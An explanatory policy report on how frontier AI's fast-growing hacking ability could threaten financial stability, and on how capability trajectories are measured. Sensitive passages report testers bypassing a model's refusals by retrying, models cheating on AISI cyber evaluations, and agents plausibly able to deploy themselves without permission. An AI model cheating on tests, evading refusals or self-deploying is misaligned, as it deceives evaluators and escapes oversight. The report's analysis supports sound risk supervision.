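# Regulating systemic cyber risk from AI: tracking capability trajectories rather than current models

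## How a cyberattack can threaten the whole financial system

Systemic cyber risk is the risk that cyber incidents disrupt the whole financial system, not only the firms attacked. Central banks worried about it well before 2026, but that year it became closely tied to progress in artificial intelligence. Frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, became able to find and exploit software flaws faster than banks and their suppliers are used to fixing them, and this ability grows within months. Financial supervisors, the public authorities that oversee banks, insurers and markets, therefore have to decide whether to write rules for existing models or for how models' abilities are developing (their capability trajectory). Some people argue that neither is necessary, because existing rules already require firms to withstand disruption whatever technology causes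 it.

### From flaw to fix

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker could use. An exploit is working code or a method that uses the flaw to break into or damage a system. A patch is a software change that removes the flaw. The security of any one bank depends heavily on whether it gets the patch before attackers get the exploit.

A researcher who finds a flaw usually reports it privately to the vendor, the company that makes the software, and keeps quiet while the vendor writes and distributes a patch. No law requires this silence, but it is standard practice, and for severe flaws it often lasts as long as 90 days, according to the European Systemic Risk Board's *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026). The board (ESRB) is the EU body that monitors risks to the financial system as a whole.

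Once the patch is out, every firm that runs the software has to install it. According to the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), staff rule out false alarms, judge how serious the flaw is, identify which systems and business services contain it, hand it to the right team, apply the fix, test it, and deploy it safely into live systems. Remediation time is the time from learning of a vulnerability to having it safely fixed in those systems. Old technology and large numbers of components from outside suppliers lengthen it. So does financial regulation, which, as the ESRB concedes, requires structured testing and validation before a firm changes an important system. The requirement is sensible, because a careless change to payment software can take a bank offline.

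Banks could tolerate this pace because attackers were slow too. Critical flaws in commercial software turned up fairly rarely, and finding them took skilled specialists a lot of work. Even after a flaw was published, there was often only a proof of concept, which showed that an attack would work in principle. Attackers still had to build a usable exploit and adapt it to a particular target. Banks used that time to rank their vulnerabilities by severity, likelihood of attack and probable damage, fix the worst at once and leave the others for later.

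Releasing a patch helps attackers find the flaw it fixes. They can compare the software before and after the change, see which lines the vendor altered, and write an exploit that works against every organisation that has not yet installed the patch. Attackers did this long before AI, but it took them time.

### From weeks to hours

On 7 April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it released only to selected partners because of its abilities in computer security. In Anthropic's internal tests the model found thousands of severe, unknown vulnerabilities across every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers put security first, for 27 years. Anthropic had not trained the model specifically for this. The skill came with general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. In *Artificial Intelligence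 and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector*, a staff note of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), Adrian, Gaidosch and colleagues (2026) consider this important for policy because it means that cyber capability can arrive as a by-product. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 followed within weeks and performed about as well in British government tests, according to *A Mythos moment?*, a Bank for International Settlements bulletin by Aldasoro, Auer and colleagues (2026).

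Both models already have successors. In *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026), the independent tester Artificial Analysis ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second. As of December, these two lead the publicly available models, and Google's Gemini 4 is also among the strongest. The financial authorities' main analyses date from May to July and use the spring models as examples.

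The ESRB concluded from the spring releases that the time defenders have to respond had collapsed. Models of this class can reportedly turn a known flaw into a usable exploit in much less than a day, and the time between a flaw's first exploitation and widespread automated attacks shrinks from weeks to hours. The ESRB itself uses the word "reportedly" and acknowledges that data on real-world use are limited, so the figure describes what the models appear able to do, not an average over recorded attacks.

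Records of real attacks point the same way, and the trend predates Mythos. Adrian and colleagues plot the mean time between the public disclosure of a vulnerability and its first confirmed use by attackers, year by year since 2018. That time has fallen markedly, and attackers now use a much larger share of these flaws on or before the day of disclosure. The measure covers only flaws that attackers exploited, so it tracks their speed but is little guide to how many flaws they target. Adrian and colleagues also cite the security company CrowdStrike, which found that intruders took an average of 29 minutes to move from the first machine they entered to others on the network, 65 percent less than a year earlier.

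Defenders can use the same models to find flaws and draft patches, but banks spend much of their remediation time on testing, approval and coordination with suppliers. These steps remain even if a model writes the patch in minutes. The ESRB describes "unpatchable time windows", in which attackers can reverse-engineer a patch sooner than a firm can test and install it. The firm must then either install the patch before it finishes testing or stay exposed. Installing early is risky because a faulty update can cause widespread damage even without an attacker. In July 2024, one from CrowdStrike crashed computers around the world, and the ESRB cites estimates that it cost Fortune 500 companies alone more than $5 billion.

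The growing number of vulnerabilities makes the choice harder. Aldasoro and colleagues counted the critical vulnerabilities entered in the US national database: about seven a day in 2018–21, ten a day in 2022–25, and almost 20 a day between 1 April and 18 May 2026. They warn against attributing the whole increase to AI, because the software industry and the number of people looking for flaws have grown too. These counts also exclude possible vulnerabilities that have not yet been published. By 22 May, according to the Bank of England, Anthropic had used Mythos Preview to identify 23,019 candidate vulnerabilities in open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse, and had disclosed 1,596 of them (about 7 percent) to the people who maintain it. Some of the rest will prove to be false alarms, but someone has to check each one.

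Ranking flaws by severity works poorly when there are so many. Each serious flaw needs its own assessment, so as their number grows, lesser flaws wait longer. Those lesser flaws are also more dangerous than they used to be, because frontier models can chain several minor ones into a serious attack.

### Separate hits and system-wide harm

All of this raises the risk for each firm, but it may not threaten the financial system as a whole. The ESRB distinguishes between *systematic* and *systemic* risk. Risk is systematic when many institutions suffer attacks independently, which increases the burden on the whole sector. It becomes systemic when the attacks harm institutions collectively and impair the financial system's ability to move payments, provide credit and settle trades.

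Suppose that each of twenty hypothetical banks has a 1 percent chance of an outage in a given week. If the outages are independent, five or more banks have outages in the same week about once in 730,000 weeks. If each bank's chance rises to 10 percent, this happens about once in 23 weeks, even though nothing connects the banks. If each bank's chance is still 1 percent but the whole risk comes from a single flaw in software that all twenty run, the average number of outages is the same as in the first case, but all twenty banks go down together an average of once every hundred weeks.

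Frontier AI could make attacks cheaper, so that every firm faces more of them, and could speed up the discovery of flaws, making it more likely that an attacker finds one the firms share. The ESRB observes that financial stability has so far depended on attacks rarely succeeding or overlapping, and on coordinated attacks being expensive. Most past incidents did not spread beyond the firm they hit. The case for systemic risk therefore rests much more on how the financial system is built, and on outages that attackers didn't cause, than on any record of attacks bringing down a financial system.

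### How the damage spreads

Shared technology is the most direct route. Banks run the same operating systems, cloud services and open-source components, so one flaw can expose many of them at once. Adrian and colleagues distinguish this from dependence on a shared provider. Banks that each run their own copy of a flawed program can in principle patch it themselves, but banks that rent a service from the same cloud company have to wait for that company to fix it. A supplier whose failure could disrupt many financial firms at once is a *critical third party*. It can disrupt its clients even without a successful break-in, for example by shutting down a service as a precaution or by being unable to help all of them at once. Firms often do not know how deep these dependencies go. EU law requires most financial firms to keep a register of their technology suppliers, but the ESRB doubts that the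 registers fully capture the suppliers' own suppliers or the open-source code they use.

Financial firms also depend on systems outside finance. Even a bank with perfect defences cannot serve customers if the telephone network is down. The IMF's *Financial Stability Risks Mount as Artificial Intelligence Fuels Cyberattacks* (2026), published on 7 May, notes that finance shares digital foundations with energy, telecommunications and public services.

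A second route is through payment systems and through clearing and settlement, where institutions work out what they owe each other after a trade and then hand over the money and securities. When one retail bank goes offline, its customers can often use another, but there are few substitutes for the system through which all the banks pay each other. TARGET, the euro area's central payment and settlement services, had an outage in February 2025, and the Bank of England's equivalent, RTGS/CHAPS, had a fault in 2023. Neither technical failure became a financial crisis, but Adrian and colleagues cite both as evidence that operational problems can spill into core markets.

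The third route is a loss of confidence, which can spread the damage to firms that were not attacked. In the first hours of an incident, outsiders cannot tell which banks are affected or how badly, so depositors and lenders may move their money to be safe. A bank losing funds must raise cash, and if it sells assets in a hurry, known as a fire sale, it pushes down their prices and weakens every other institution that holds them. The IMF said in its May analysis that extreme losses from a cyber incident could cause funding strains, raise doubts about solvency, and spread to wider markets. The ESRB believes that repeated short disruptions may do similar harm more slowly by persuading the public that the system is fragile.

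The IMF did not estimate how likely any of this is. It said the risk was limited in May because the most capable models were not yet widely available and because much of finance uses closed, specialised software, which is harder to attack than open-source code. It expected both protections to weaken quickly. The ESRB thinks defenders will probably gain more from AI than attackers in the longer term, as happened with earlier technologies, but it is worried about the short to medium term.

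Financial firms ranked cyberattack high before any of these models appeared. In the Bank of England's *Systemic Risk Survey Results* (2026), 82 percent of respondents named it among their top five risks to the UK financial system, and 26 percent put it first. Only geopolitical risk, at 95 percent, was named more often. The 57 firms answered between 19 January and 16 February, weeks before the Mythos announcement. The 82 percent was two points lower than in the previous survey, and the figure has moved between 70 and 85 percent since late 2022. The survey is good evidence that the industry takes cyber risk seriously, but not that AI has raised that risk. About a third of respondents did list AI as a separate risk, though the concerns that stood out were inflated share prices and lost jobs.

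### The supervisors and their tools

Firms have reasons to fix their own systems, but a bank that finds and reports a flaw in common software pays for work that also benefits every other user. Aldasoro and colleagues argue that firms will therefore search for and disclose too few flaws, and that this justifies public coordination. The authorities that might provide it work at different levels.

| Level | Main bodies | What they can do |
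|---|---|---|
| Individual firms | UK: Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA, part of the Bank of England) and Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). EU: European Central Bank and national authorities. US: Federal Reserve and other agencies | Apply binding rules, inspect firms, demand changes |
| A whole financial system | UK: the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee. EU: ESRB | Look for shared weaknesses, issue warnings, recommend or direct action by other authorities (the ESRB can only warn and recommend) |
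| International | Financial Stability Board (FSB), Basel Committee (banks), IOSCO (securities markets), IMF, G7 Cyber Expert Group | Agree principles, compare national practice, advise governments; no direct power over firms |

Binding rules are the strongest regulatory tool but usually the slowest to change. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, in effect since January 2025, sets requirements for how financial firms manage technology risk. The UK has an operational resilience regime and a separate regime for critical third parties, which the Bank of England says is not yet operational.

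A supervisory expectation is a supervisor's published statement of what it wants firms to do under existing rules. Supervisors can issue one in weeks. In May 2026, the month after the Mythos announcement, the Bank of England, the FCA and the UK finance ministry issued a joint statement on frontier AI that stayed within the existing framework. They asked boards to understand the risk, and asked firms to handle vulnerabilities faster and at greater scale, keep track of outside software and prepare to recover from attacks.

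Tests show whether firms can meet the rules and expectations. In the UK's CBEST scheme, specialists imitate real attackers against a firm's live systems. The Financial Policy Committee also runs cyber stress tests, which examine how well the financial system as a whole would withstand a hypothetical disruption. The Bank of England is now adding AI scenarios to its testing and giving more weight to disruption that affects many firms at once.

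Public warnings are not binding, but international bodies have few other ways to reach firms directly. Some months before Mythos, the G7 Cyber Expert Group (2025), which advises finance ministers and central bank governors, was urging governments to monitor AI's effect on cyber risk. The ESRB's warning of July 2026 went further and called for coordinated action across the EU. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Financial Stability Board Sounds the Alarm Over Frontier AI Risks*, Andrew Bailey, who chairs the FSB and is Governor of the Bank of England, told firms and authorities to prepare for more vulnerabilities and faster patching, and for new operational problems if their testing and recovery processes could not adapt.

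## How the path of AI cyber capability is measured

A capability trajectory is the measured path of what the best AI models can do over time, with its uncertainty. A single test score is only one point on that path, so measuring progress requires comparing it with earlier results. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models for dangerous abilities, reviewed past tests and found that in 2023 the best models managed only apprentice-level hacking tasks, which suit someone with less than a year's experience. No model could complete expert-level tasks before April 2025. When AISI tested Mythos Preview in April 2026, the model succeeded at expert-level tasks 73 percent of the time.

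A trajectory covers only models that have already been tested. Reading it as a forecast, as people often do, assumes that whatever drove past progress will continue. A trajectory also doesn't measure harm. Testers may switch off a model's safeguards and give it an undefended target, but the damage the same model does in the world depends on who can use it and how well their victims protect themselves.

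### From task length to time horizon

Hacking tasks vary so much that a plain count of successes means little. METR, a research nonprofit that evaluates AI models, uses human working time as a common unit, and AISI has adopted the idea for cyber tasks. The result is a time horizon: the length of task, in human expert time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. AISI explained its version in May 2026 in AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

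AISI starts with narrow tasks. Each one tests a particular skill, such as attacking a web application or working out what a program does without its source code, by having the model find and exploit a weakness in a self-contained setup. In a July 2026 comparison, AISI used 70 of these tasks at four levels of difficulty, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*.

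Every task then needs a length, which is the time a human expert takes to complete it. AISI timed experts on more than a third of the tasks. For the rest, experts estimated the time, and their estimates may be too high or too low.

Next the model attempts the tasks, about five times each for recent models. It gets a simple set of tools and at most 2.5 million tokens per task (tokens are the word fragments that a model reads and writes). Success becomes rarer as tasks get longer, and testers fit a curve to the results to see how quickly it falls off. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes a logistic curve, which in its usual form is

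p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here p is the chance of success on a task that takes an expert time t, h is the task length at which that chance is 50 percent (the 50 percent horizon), and b sets how steeply the chance falls as tasks get longer. AISI mostly quotes the 80 percent horizon. Horizons at different success rates are not directly comparable. If b is 1, for example, a model with a 50 percent horizon of 64 minutes has an 80 percent horizon of 16 minutes.

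AISI estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025, would succeed 80 percent of the time at cyber tasks that take experts 16 minutes. The estimate assumes a budget of 2.5 million tokens per task and applies to tasks that resemble those in AISI's collection.

The 16 minutes is how long the task takes a person. METR points out that models usually finish several times faster. A model's chance of success also varies among tasks of the same length. GPT-5 had a 50 percent horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes in METR's tests. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always solved about a third, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An attacker can therefore run a model repeatedly and still fail at some tasks.

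In the last step, AISI estimates the trend by fitting an exponential curve to the horizon of the most capable model at each date. If the horizon starts at H₀ and doubles every D months, it is H₀ × 2^(m/D) after m months. METR found that an exponential curve fitted its own data, on models from 2019 to March 2025, much better than a straight line or a hyperbolic curve. AISI calls its curve an imperfect model and says that it is neither a prediction nor a fixed law.

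### How quickly the horizon doubles

In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon on its cyber tasks was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, counting from late 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared. At 8 months the horizon grows almost threefold in a year, and at 4.7 months almost sixfold.

AISI checked whether the newer figure depended on any one model by leaving out each model in turn, and the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. The true uncertainty is wider, because this check doesn't account for errors in the human completion times or an unlucky choice of tasks. The trend is also based on only a few models.

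Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed well above both the 8-month and 4.7-month trends. In May, AISI could not tell whether this was an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, made similar estimates after testing models on 291 offensive cyber tasks with the help of ten professional security experts. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, the 50 percent horizon doubled every 9.8 months for models since 2019 and every 5.7 months for those since 2024. The best models in the study, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, had horizons of about three hours. Both were above the two trend lines, as 4o4-ai's *Import AI 452* notes, so the acceleration was visible before Mythos.

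METR's tasks are mainly in software engineering, a broader skill that overlaps with hacking. AISI used METR's data to calculate a doubling time of 4.2 months since late 2024, or 4 months with Mythos Preview included. METR added much longer tasks in November 2026, and *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports a doubling time of about 3.6 months after that update.

| Estimate | Tasks | Models covered | Doubling time |
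|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, November 2025 | Cyber | Up to late 2025 | 8 months |
| AISI, February 2026 | Cyber | Since late 2024 | 4.7 months |
| Lyptus Research, in The Decoder | Offensive cyber | Since 2019 | 9.8 months |
| Lyptus Research, in The Decoder | Offensive cyber | Since 2024 | 5.7 months |
| METR data, calculated by AISI | Mainly software | Since late 2024, without Mythos Preview | 4.2 months |
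| METR's November 2026 update, in Faisal | Mainly software, with longer tasks | Up to GPT-6 Astra | 3.6 months |

The recent estimates all fall between about three and a half and six months. They are not fully independent, because the groups use versions of METR's method and test many of the same models. Their agreement is therefore better evidence against a fluke in one set of tasks than against a flaw in the method.

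The studies' estimates of the horizons themselves differ much more. Peters (2025), in *Extending cyber task horizons*, reported a doubling time of roughly 5 months on five cyber benchmarks, but a 50 percent horizon of only 6 minutes for the best models of June 2025. Lyptus's three hours, for models from early 2026, is about 30 times as long. At a five-month doubling time, that increase would take about two years, but the models are less than a year apart. Much of the difference must therefore come from how the two studies ran their tests. Peters's study gave each model only a single shot.

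Errors in human task times affect doubling times less than horizons, because only an error that varies with task length can alter the trend. If every expert in a study took twice as long as a faster expert would have, every horizon would be twice as long as it should be, but the months between doublings would be unchanged. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reworked METR's analysis with uncertain human times and found that doubling times always moved by less than 10 percent, while horizons could move by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. One untested possibility is that METR had stronger experts on the harder tasks, which would make those tasks look shorter than they are and could change the doubling time.

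A factor of 2.3 is about 1.2 doublings, which take between five and six months at 4.7 months per doubling. A supervisor's estimate of when models will reach a particular horizon could therefore be wrong by that much in either direction, even if the doubling time is exactly right.

### How long until an eight-hour task?

A supervisor in the autumn of 2025, just after the release of Sonnet 4.5, might want to know when models will reliably complete cyber tasks that take an expert a full eight-hour working day. Eight hours is 30 times Sonnet 4.5's 16-minute horizon, or 4.9 doublings. If the horizon doubles every 8 months, models will reach eight hours in about 39 months, at the end of 2028. If it doubles every 4.7 months, they will reach it in 23 months, in the late summer of 2027.

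By May 2026, Mythos Preview had solved all six of AISI's tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt within the 2.5-million-token limit. GPT-5.5 had done the same on five of them, and it also solved the sixth on every attempt once AISI lifted the limit.

The results do not support an estimate as precise as a doubling time of about six weeks, which would follow if the horizon had reached eight hours in well under eight months. Estimating a model's horizon from a fitted curve depends on seeing where the model starts to fail, and Mythos Preview did not fail on the long tasks. AISI's longest task takes 12 hours, so the collection does not show how sharply success would drop on tasks of 20 or 40 hours.

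Six tasks are also too few to establish 80 percent reliability at eight hours, even with a perfect score. If they were a random sample of all day-long cyber tasks, a model that could solve only 61 percent of such tasks would still have about one chance in twenty of getting all six right. AISI also has only a few human timings for these six, so the tasks may be easier or harder than their stated lengths suggest. The safe conclusion is that progress ran far ahead of both trends, by an amount the test could not measure.

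METR had the same trouble with software tasks. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes its January 2026 collection of 228 tasks, 31 of them at least eight hours long. That was many more long tasks than AISI had, but by May METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. A post on the forum LessWrong, *You're gonna need a bigger boat*, objected that METR's chart cut off the upper part of the uncertainty range for Opus 4.6, so readers could not see that the model might be as much as a year ahead of the trend.

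In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, used the software trend to forecast the longest 50 percent horizon at the end of the year. The longest measured by 14 January was about five hours, and the long-run trend implied a little under 20 by then. Cotra guessed 24 hours, allowing for some acceleration. Within weeks METR estimated about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, called the January forecasts much too conservative. But the estimate's 95 percent confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so Opus 4.6 might have barely improved on its predecessor or far exceeded the forecast for December.

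### The effect of the token limit

AISI's limit of 2.5 million tokens makes models from different years comparable, but it understates what newer models can do, because they can make use of more tokens. Such limits mattered little for older models. AISI and the security company Irregular explained in March 2026 that those models tended to lose track of their work or get stuck after a mistake, so a larger token budget mostly made their failures more expensive.

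A token limit affects long tasks most, because they need more tokens. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates that a model needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour-long task, and billions for a week of work. A model may therefore fail a long task because it ran out of tokens, not because it lacked the ability. Models solved about 8 percent of AISI's narrow cyber tasks only when the budget reached 10 million tokens or more.

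The token budget affects both the horizon and how fast it grows. For models released over the preceding year, AISI found that the trend was about 60 percent steeper with 50 million tokens per task than with 2.5 million. That difference would shorten a doubling time of 4.7 months to about 2.9, although this is only illustrative because the 4.7-month figure covers a longer period. With the larger budget, the best models' 80 percent horizon rose from roughly 2 hours to 14.

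A horizon comes from a curve fitted to all of a model's results, so failures on shorter tasks can lower it. This could explain the 2-hour figure despite Mythos Preview's perfect record on much longer tasks under the same limit. The fitting method also matters when a model almost never fails on the longest tasks. It would be unwise to combine numbers from AISI's two analyses into one series.

Lyptus found a similar effect. GPT-5.3 Codex's 50 percent horizon rose from 3.1 hours with a budget of two million tokens to 10.5 hours with ten million. A doubling time is therefore incomplete without the token budget used to measure it. A fixed budget has advantages for tracking change, but the larger budget is a better guide to what a well-funded attacker could do.

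### Attacks on simulated networks

Narrow tasks test skills one at a time, but a real intruder must chain dozens of steps across several machines. AISI therefore also uses cyber ranges, simulated computer networks on which a model has to carry out a full attack.

AISI tested seven models from August 2024 to February 2026 on two cyber ranges. "The Last Ones" imitates a company network with about 20 machines in four separate sections, and its 32-step attack would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. "Cooling Tower" is a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, the kind of computer system that runs physical equipment. The resulting paper, *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, found that performance rose steadily each time the token budget was multiplied by the same factor, with no sign of levelling off.

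None of those seven models finished either range. An early version of Mythos Preview was the first to complete "The Last Ones", in 3 of 10 attempts, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. A later version completed it in 6 of 10 attempts and also completed "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10. GPT-5.5 completed "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10 attempts but never completed "Cooling Tower". Each attempt had a budget of up to 100 million tokens, and AISI thought a larger budget would have improved the results further.

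Ten attempts give only a rough success rate. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true rate of 7 to 65 percent, and six with 26 to 88 percent. Some of the improvement on "The Last Ones" between the two versions of Mythos Preview could therefore be luck, but no earlier model had completed "Cooling Tower". AISI concluded that a later version of an existing model can change its estimate of the frontier. A list of release dates is therefore an incomplete record of progress.

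A more serious limitation of the ranges is that both networks were small and undefended, and the model started with access to the network. No security team was watching for an intruder or disconnecting the machines under attack. Success shows that a model can plan and carry out a long attack on a weak network, but it is much weaker evidence that a model could do the same to a bank with a round-the-clock security team. AISI acknowledged this limitation in May and announced plans for harder ranges with active defences.

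### Results from the second half of 2026

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) describes the hardest range so far. "Zero Energy" has stronger security controls than "The Last Ones" and, unlike AISI's earlier ranges, no weakness planted for the model to find. AISI and the security firm SpecterOps spent five months designing, building and securing it, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design.

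*GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra solved the test in all 12 runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. The median solution took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and GPT-6 Astra 42.6 hours. Both models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before. AISI had disabled the models' cyber safeguards, so the results show what the models can do rather than what an ordinary user can get from them.

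In July, GPT-5.6 Sol was the best model on "The Last Ones", ahead of Claude Mythos 5, but it failed every attempt at the "Zero Energy" range. With GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI introduced in September, "Zero Energy" went from unsolved to solved on every attempt in a single model generation. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, had expected it to remain unsolved "for a lot longer". The NCSC responded the same day with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026).

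These results are strong evidence that progress continued after Mythos, and make an isolated jump in the spring a less likely explanation. But they don't provide a new doubling time. "Zero Energy" was too hard for one model and too easy for the next, so it reveals little about the size of the gap between them. It already needs a harder replacement, at least for measuring whether the newest models can break in at all.

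Many other tests are also saturated, meaning the best models get nearly everything right, so their scores no longer distinguish between them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 100 percent on ExploitBench, a test of hacking skill. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes hacking challenges that novices found very hard even with eight hours and a chatbot based on the best models of August 2025. People with no cyber expertise can now solve all of them in under an hour with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool.

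Models still score well below the maximum on some tests. One is Irregular's FrontierCyber, in which models look for unknown vulnerabilities in real software and hardware. According to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-6 Astra solved 63 percent of the easy challenges, 30 percent of the medium ones and 39 percent of the hard ones. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored between 14 and 17 percent at all three levels. Neither model solved any challenge in the top category, "Elite". Both did slightly better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones, so the labels evidently don't match what models find difficult.

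Cheating is a newer complication, and in July 2026 AISI reported finding it in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A model that reaches the answer in a way the testers did not intend may have shown some skill, but not the skill they meant to measure. METR uses software and human reviewers to look for cheating in its runs and corrects the scores, which is one reason its evaluations usually take at least a week or two.

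The best recent measurements of pace therefore come from software tasks. Faisal reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about 40 hours. That matches Cotra's optimistic forecast for the end of 2026, although METR has changed its collection of tasks since the forecast. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) say in METR's account of the update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that these capabilities are also becoming harder to measure.

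METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models have improved fastest at work that a computer can check automatically, and lag where success is a matter of judgment. Much of hacking can be checked automatically, because an exploit either works or it doesn't. Slower progress on tasks that require judgment is therefore a poor reason to expect slower progress in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, though it may matter more for choosing targets or staying hidden from an alert defender.

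## From what models can do to the risk a system faces

GPT-6.2 Astra broke into AISI's hardest simulated network on every attempt when testers ran it with its safeguards disabled. The same skill damages a bank only if someone hostile gets hold of it, can afford to run it, and finds a weakness that the bank or one of its suppliers has not fixed. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC expects AI to make hostile actors faster and more efficient, but thinks it is unlikely to change their basic goals.

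The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee agreed in June 2026 that the effect on financial stability would depend on the pace of further capability gains, how far those capabilities spread to malicious actors, and how quickly and effectively firms adapt their defences (*Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 26 June 2026*, 2026).

### Capability, spread and adaptation

Further capability gains matter because the models of early summer still had important gaps. AISI had not tested them against active defenders. In a May report cited by the Bank of England, METR found that the most advanced AI agents inside AI companies plausibly had the means to deploy themselves without permission, but could not do so robustly. METR was not testing hacking, so this is only indirect evidence that models struggle to work covertly for long periods.

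The FPC warned firms not to rely on these limits, because the abilities models lacked were close to ones improving quickly, such as recovering from errors and completing long sequences of steps. By December two models had solved "Zero Energy". According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), the NCSC called this "a significant step up in cyber capability" and told organisations to expose less to the internet and patch within hours.

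The spread of these capabilities to malicious actors depends partly on the companies that build the models. They keep the parameters of their best models secret, and either restrict access to trusted users or add guardrails meant to block harmful requests. For this reason, the FPC thought in July that defenders could probably use frontier AI more easily than attackers could. But it expected these barriers only to delay misuse. Attackers can get around the guardrails, take over a trusted customer's account or steal the model itself. The price of running a model of a given capability also keeps falling, and open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter, are not far behind closed ones.

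Adaptation is the factor that banks and supervisors control most directly. Software makers are already finding more flaws in their own products. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, usually reports fewer than five vulnerabilities a month, but its May 2026 update covered 26, most of them found by frontier models. Mozilla fixed 423 bugs in its Firefox browser in one month, about 20 times its normal number, according to the Bank. Aldasoro and colleagues report a sixfold increase in Firefox security fixes, presumably because they compared it with a busier period. These fixes make the products safer only for customers who install them.

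Little's law, a result from queueing theory, gives an idea of how much faster those customers must fix vulnerabilities. In a steady state, the average number of unfixed vulnerabilities equals the rate at which new ones arrive multiplied by the average remediation time. Suppose a bank learns of 100 relevant vulnerabilities a month and takes an average of one month to fix each. About 100 are then open at any moment. If the rate rises to 200 a month, the bank must halve its average remediation time to keep the number at 100. If it can fix only 150 a month, there is no steady state, and the backlog grows by 50 a month, or 600 in a year.

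In May the FCA, Bank of England and Treasury asked firms to consider automated and AI-enabled defences that could keep pace with AI-driven attacks. The FPC thinks that access to AI tools won't be enough, because each manual step becomes a bigger disadvantage as attackers speed up. Smaller firms often have simpler systems, but they also have fewer specialists and depend more on outside software companies for fixes.

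### The FPC's three scenarios

All three factors are very uncertain, so in July the FPC set out three indicative scenarios. It called them the best case, the worst case and an alternative, which this report calls the middle case.

| Scenario | AI and attackers | Defenders | Unfixed vulnerabilities | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best case | Offensive capability does not grow or spread rapidly | Major firms, key suppliers and important open-source projects stay ahead of attackers | Broadly stable | Constant operational strain, faulty patches, dependence on a few AI companies |
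| Middle case | Capability improves, but models still cannot reliably attack well-defended targets at scale on their own | Large firms adapt, while smaller firms and suppliers often lag | No rapid rise in firms' own backlogs | Trouble at a shared supplier, or in energy or telecoms, disrupts many firms at once |
| Worst case | Capability improves rapidly and attackers get it quickly | Firms adapt too slowly | Sharp rise | Simultaneous attacks and untested emergency patches disrupt payments, trading and settlement |

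The large banks cope in both the best and the middle case. The two cases differ mostly in what happens at the small software suppliers, managed service companies and telephone networks that many banks share. A bank could therefore meet every target for its own patching and still face the middle case. In the worst case, the banks' own patching backlogs also grow. The same weakness is more likely to be unpatched at several firms when an attacker finds it, and suppliers may be unable to help all their clients at once.

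Even the best case involves more disruption than firms are used to, because the FPC expects much faster and more frequent patching in every scenario. If the hypothetical bank keeps up by making 200 fixes a month instead of 100, and one fix in a thousand causes an outage, it will average 2.4 such outages a year instead of 1.2. Because these outages happen without an attacker, the FPC treats patching itself as a possible source of systemic risk.

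The FPC describes only three of the eight combinations that are possible when three factors can each go well or badly. It leaves out, for example, rapid progress in AI that defenders adopt just as rapidly. This omission matters because the best case requires that frontier models do *not* rapidly gain offensive capability, and after "Zero Energy" it is hard to argue that this condition holds. Rapid gains in offensive capability are not enough to produce the worst case, which also requires rapid spread and slow adaptation. The Bank has kept the subject under review and plans to include frontier AI in its 2027 operational resilience stress test, according to Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026).

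### How far open-weight models lag behind

The diffusion lag is the delay between a capability appearing in the best restricted model and becoming available to almost anyone. Open-weight models provide a way to measure it. Once a company publishes a model's parameters, it can no longer monitor users, ban them or withdraw the model, and others can remove the safeguards. When DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model, refused some of AISI's hacking tasks, the testers got past the refusals by trying again a few times.

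In July 2026 AISI compared open and closed models on the same tests. It matched each open model with the closed model that performed about as well and counted the months between their release dates. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

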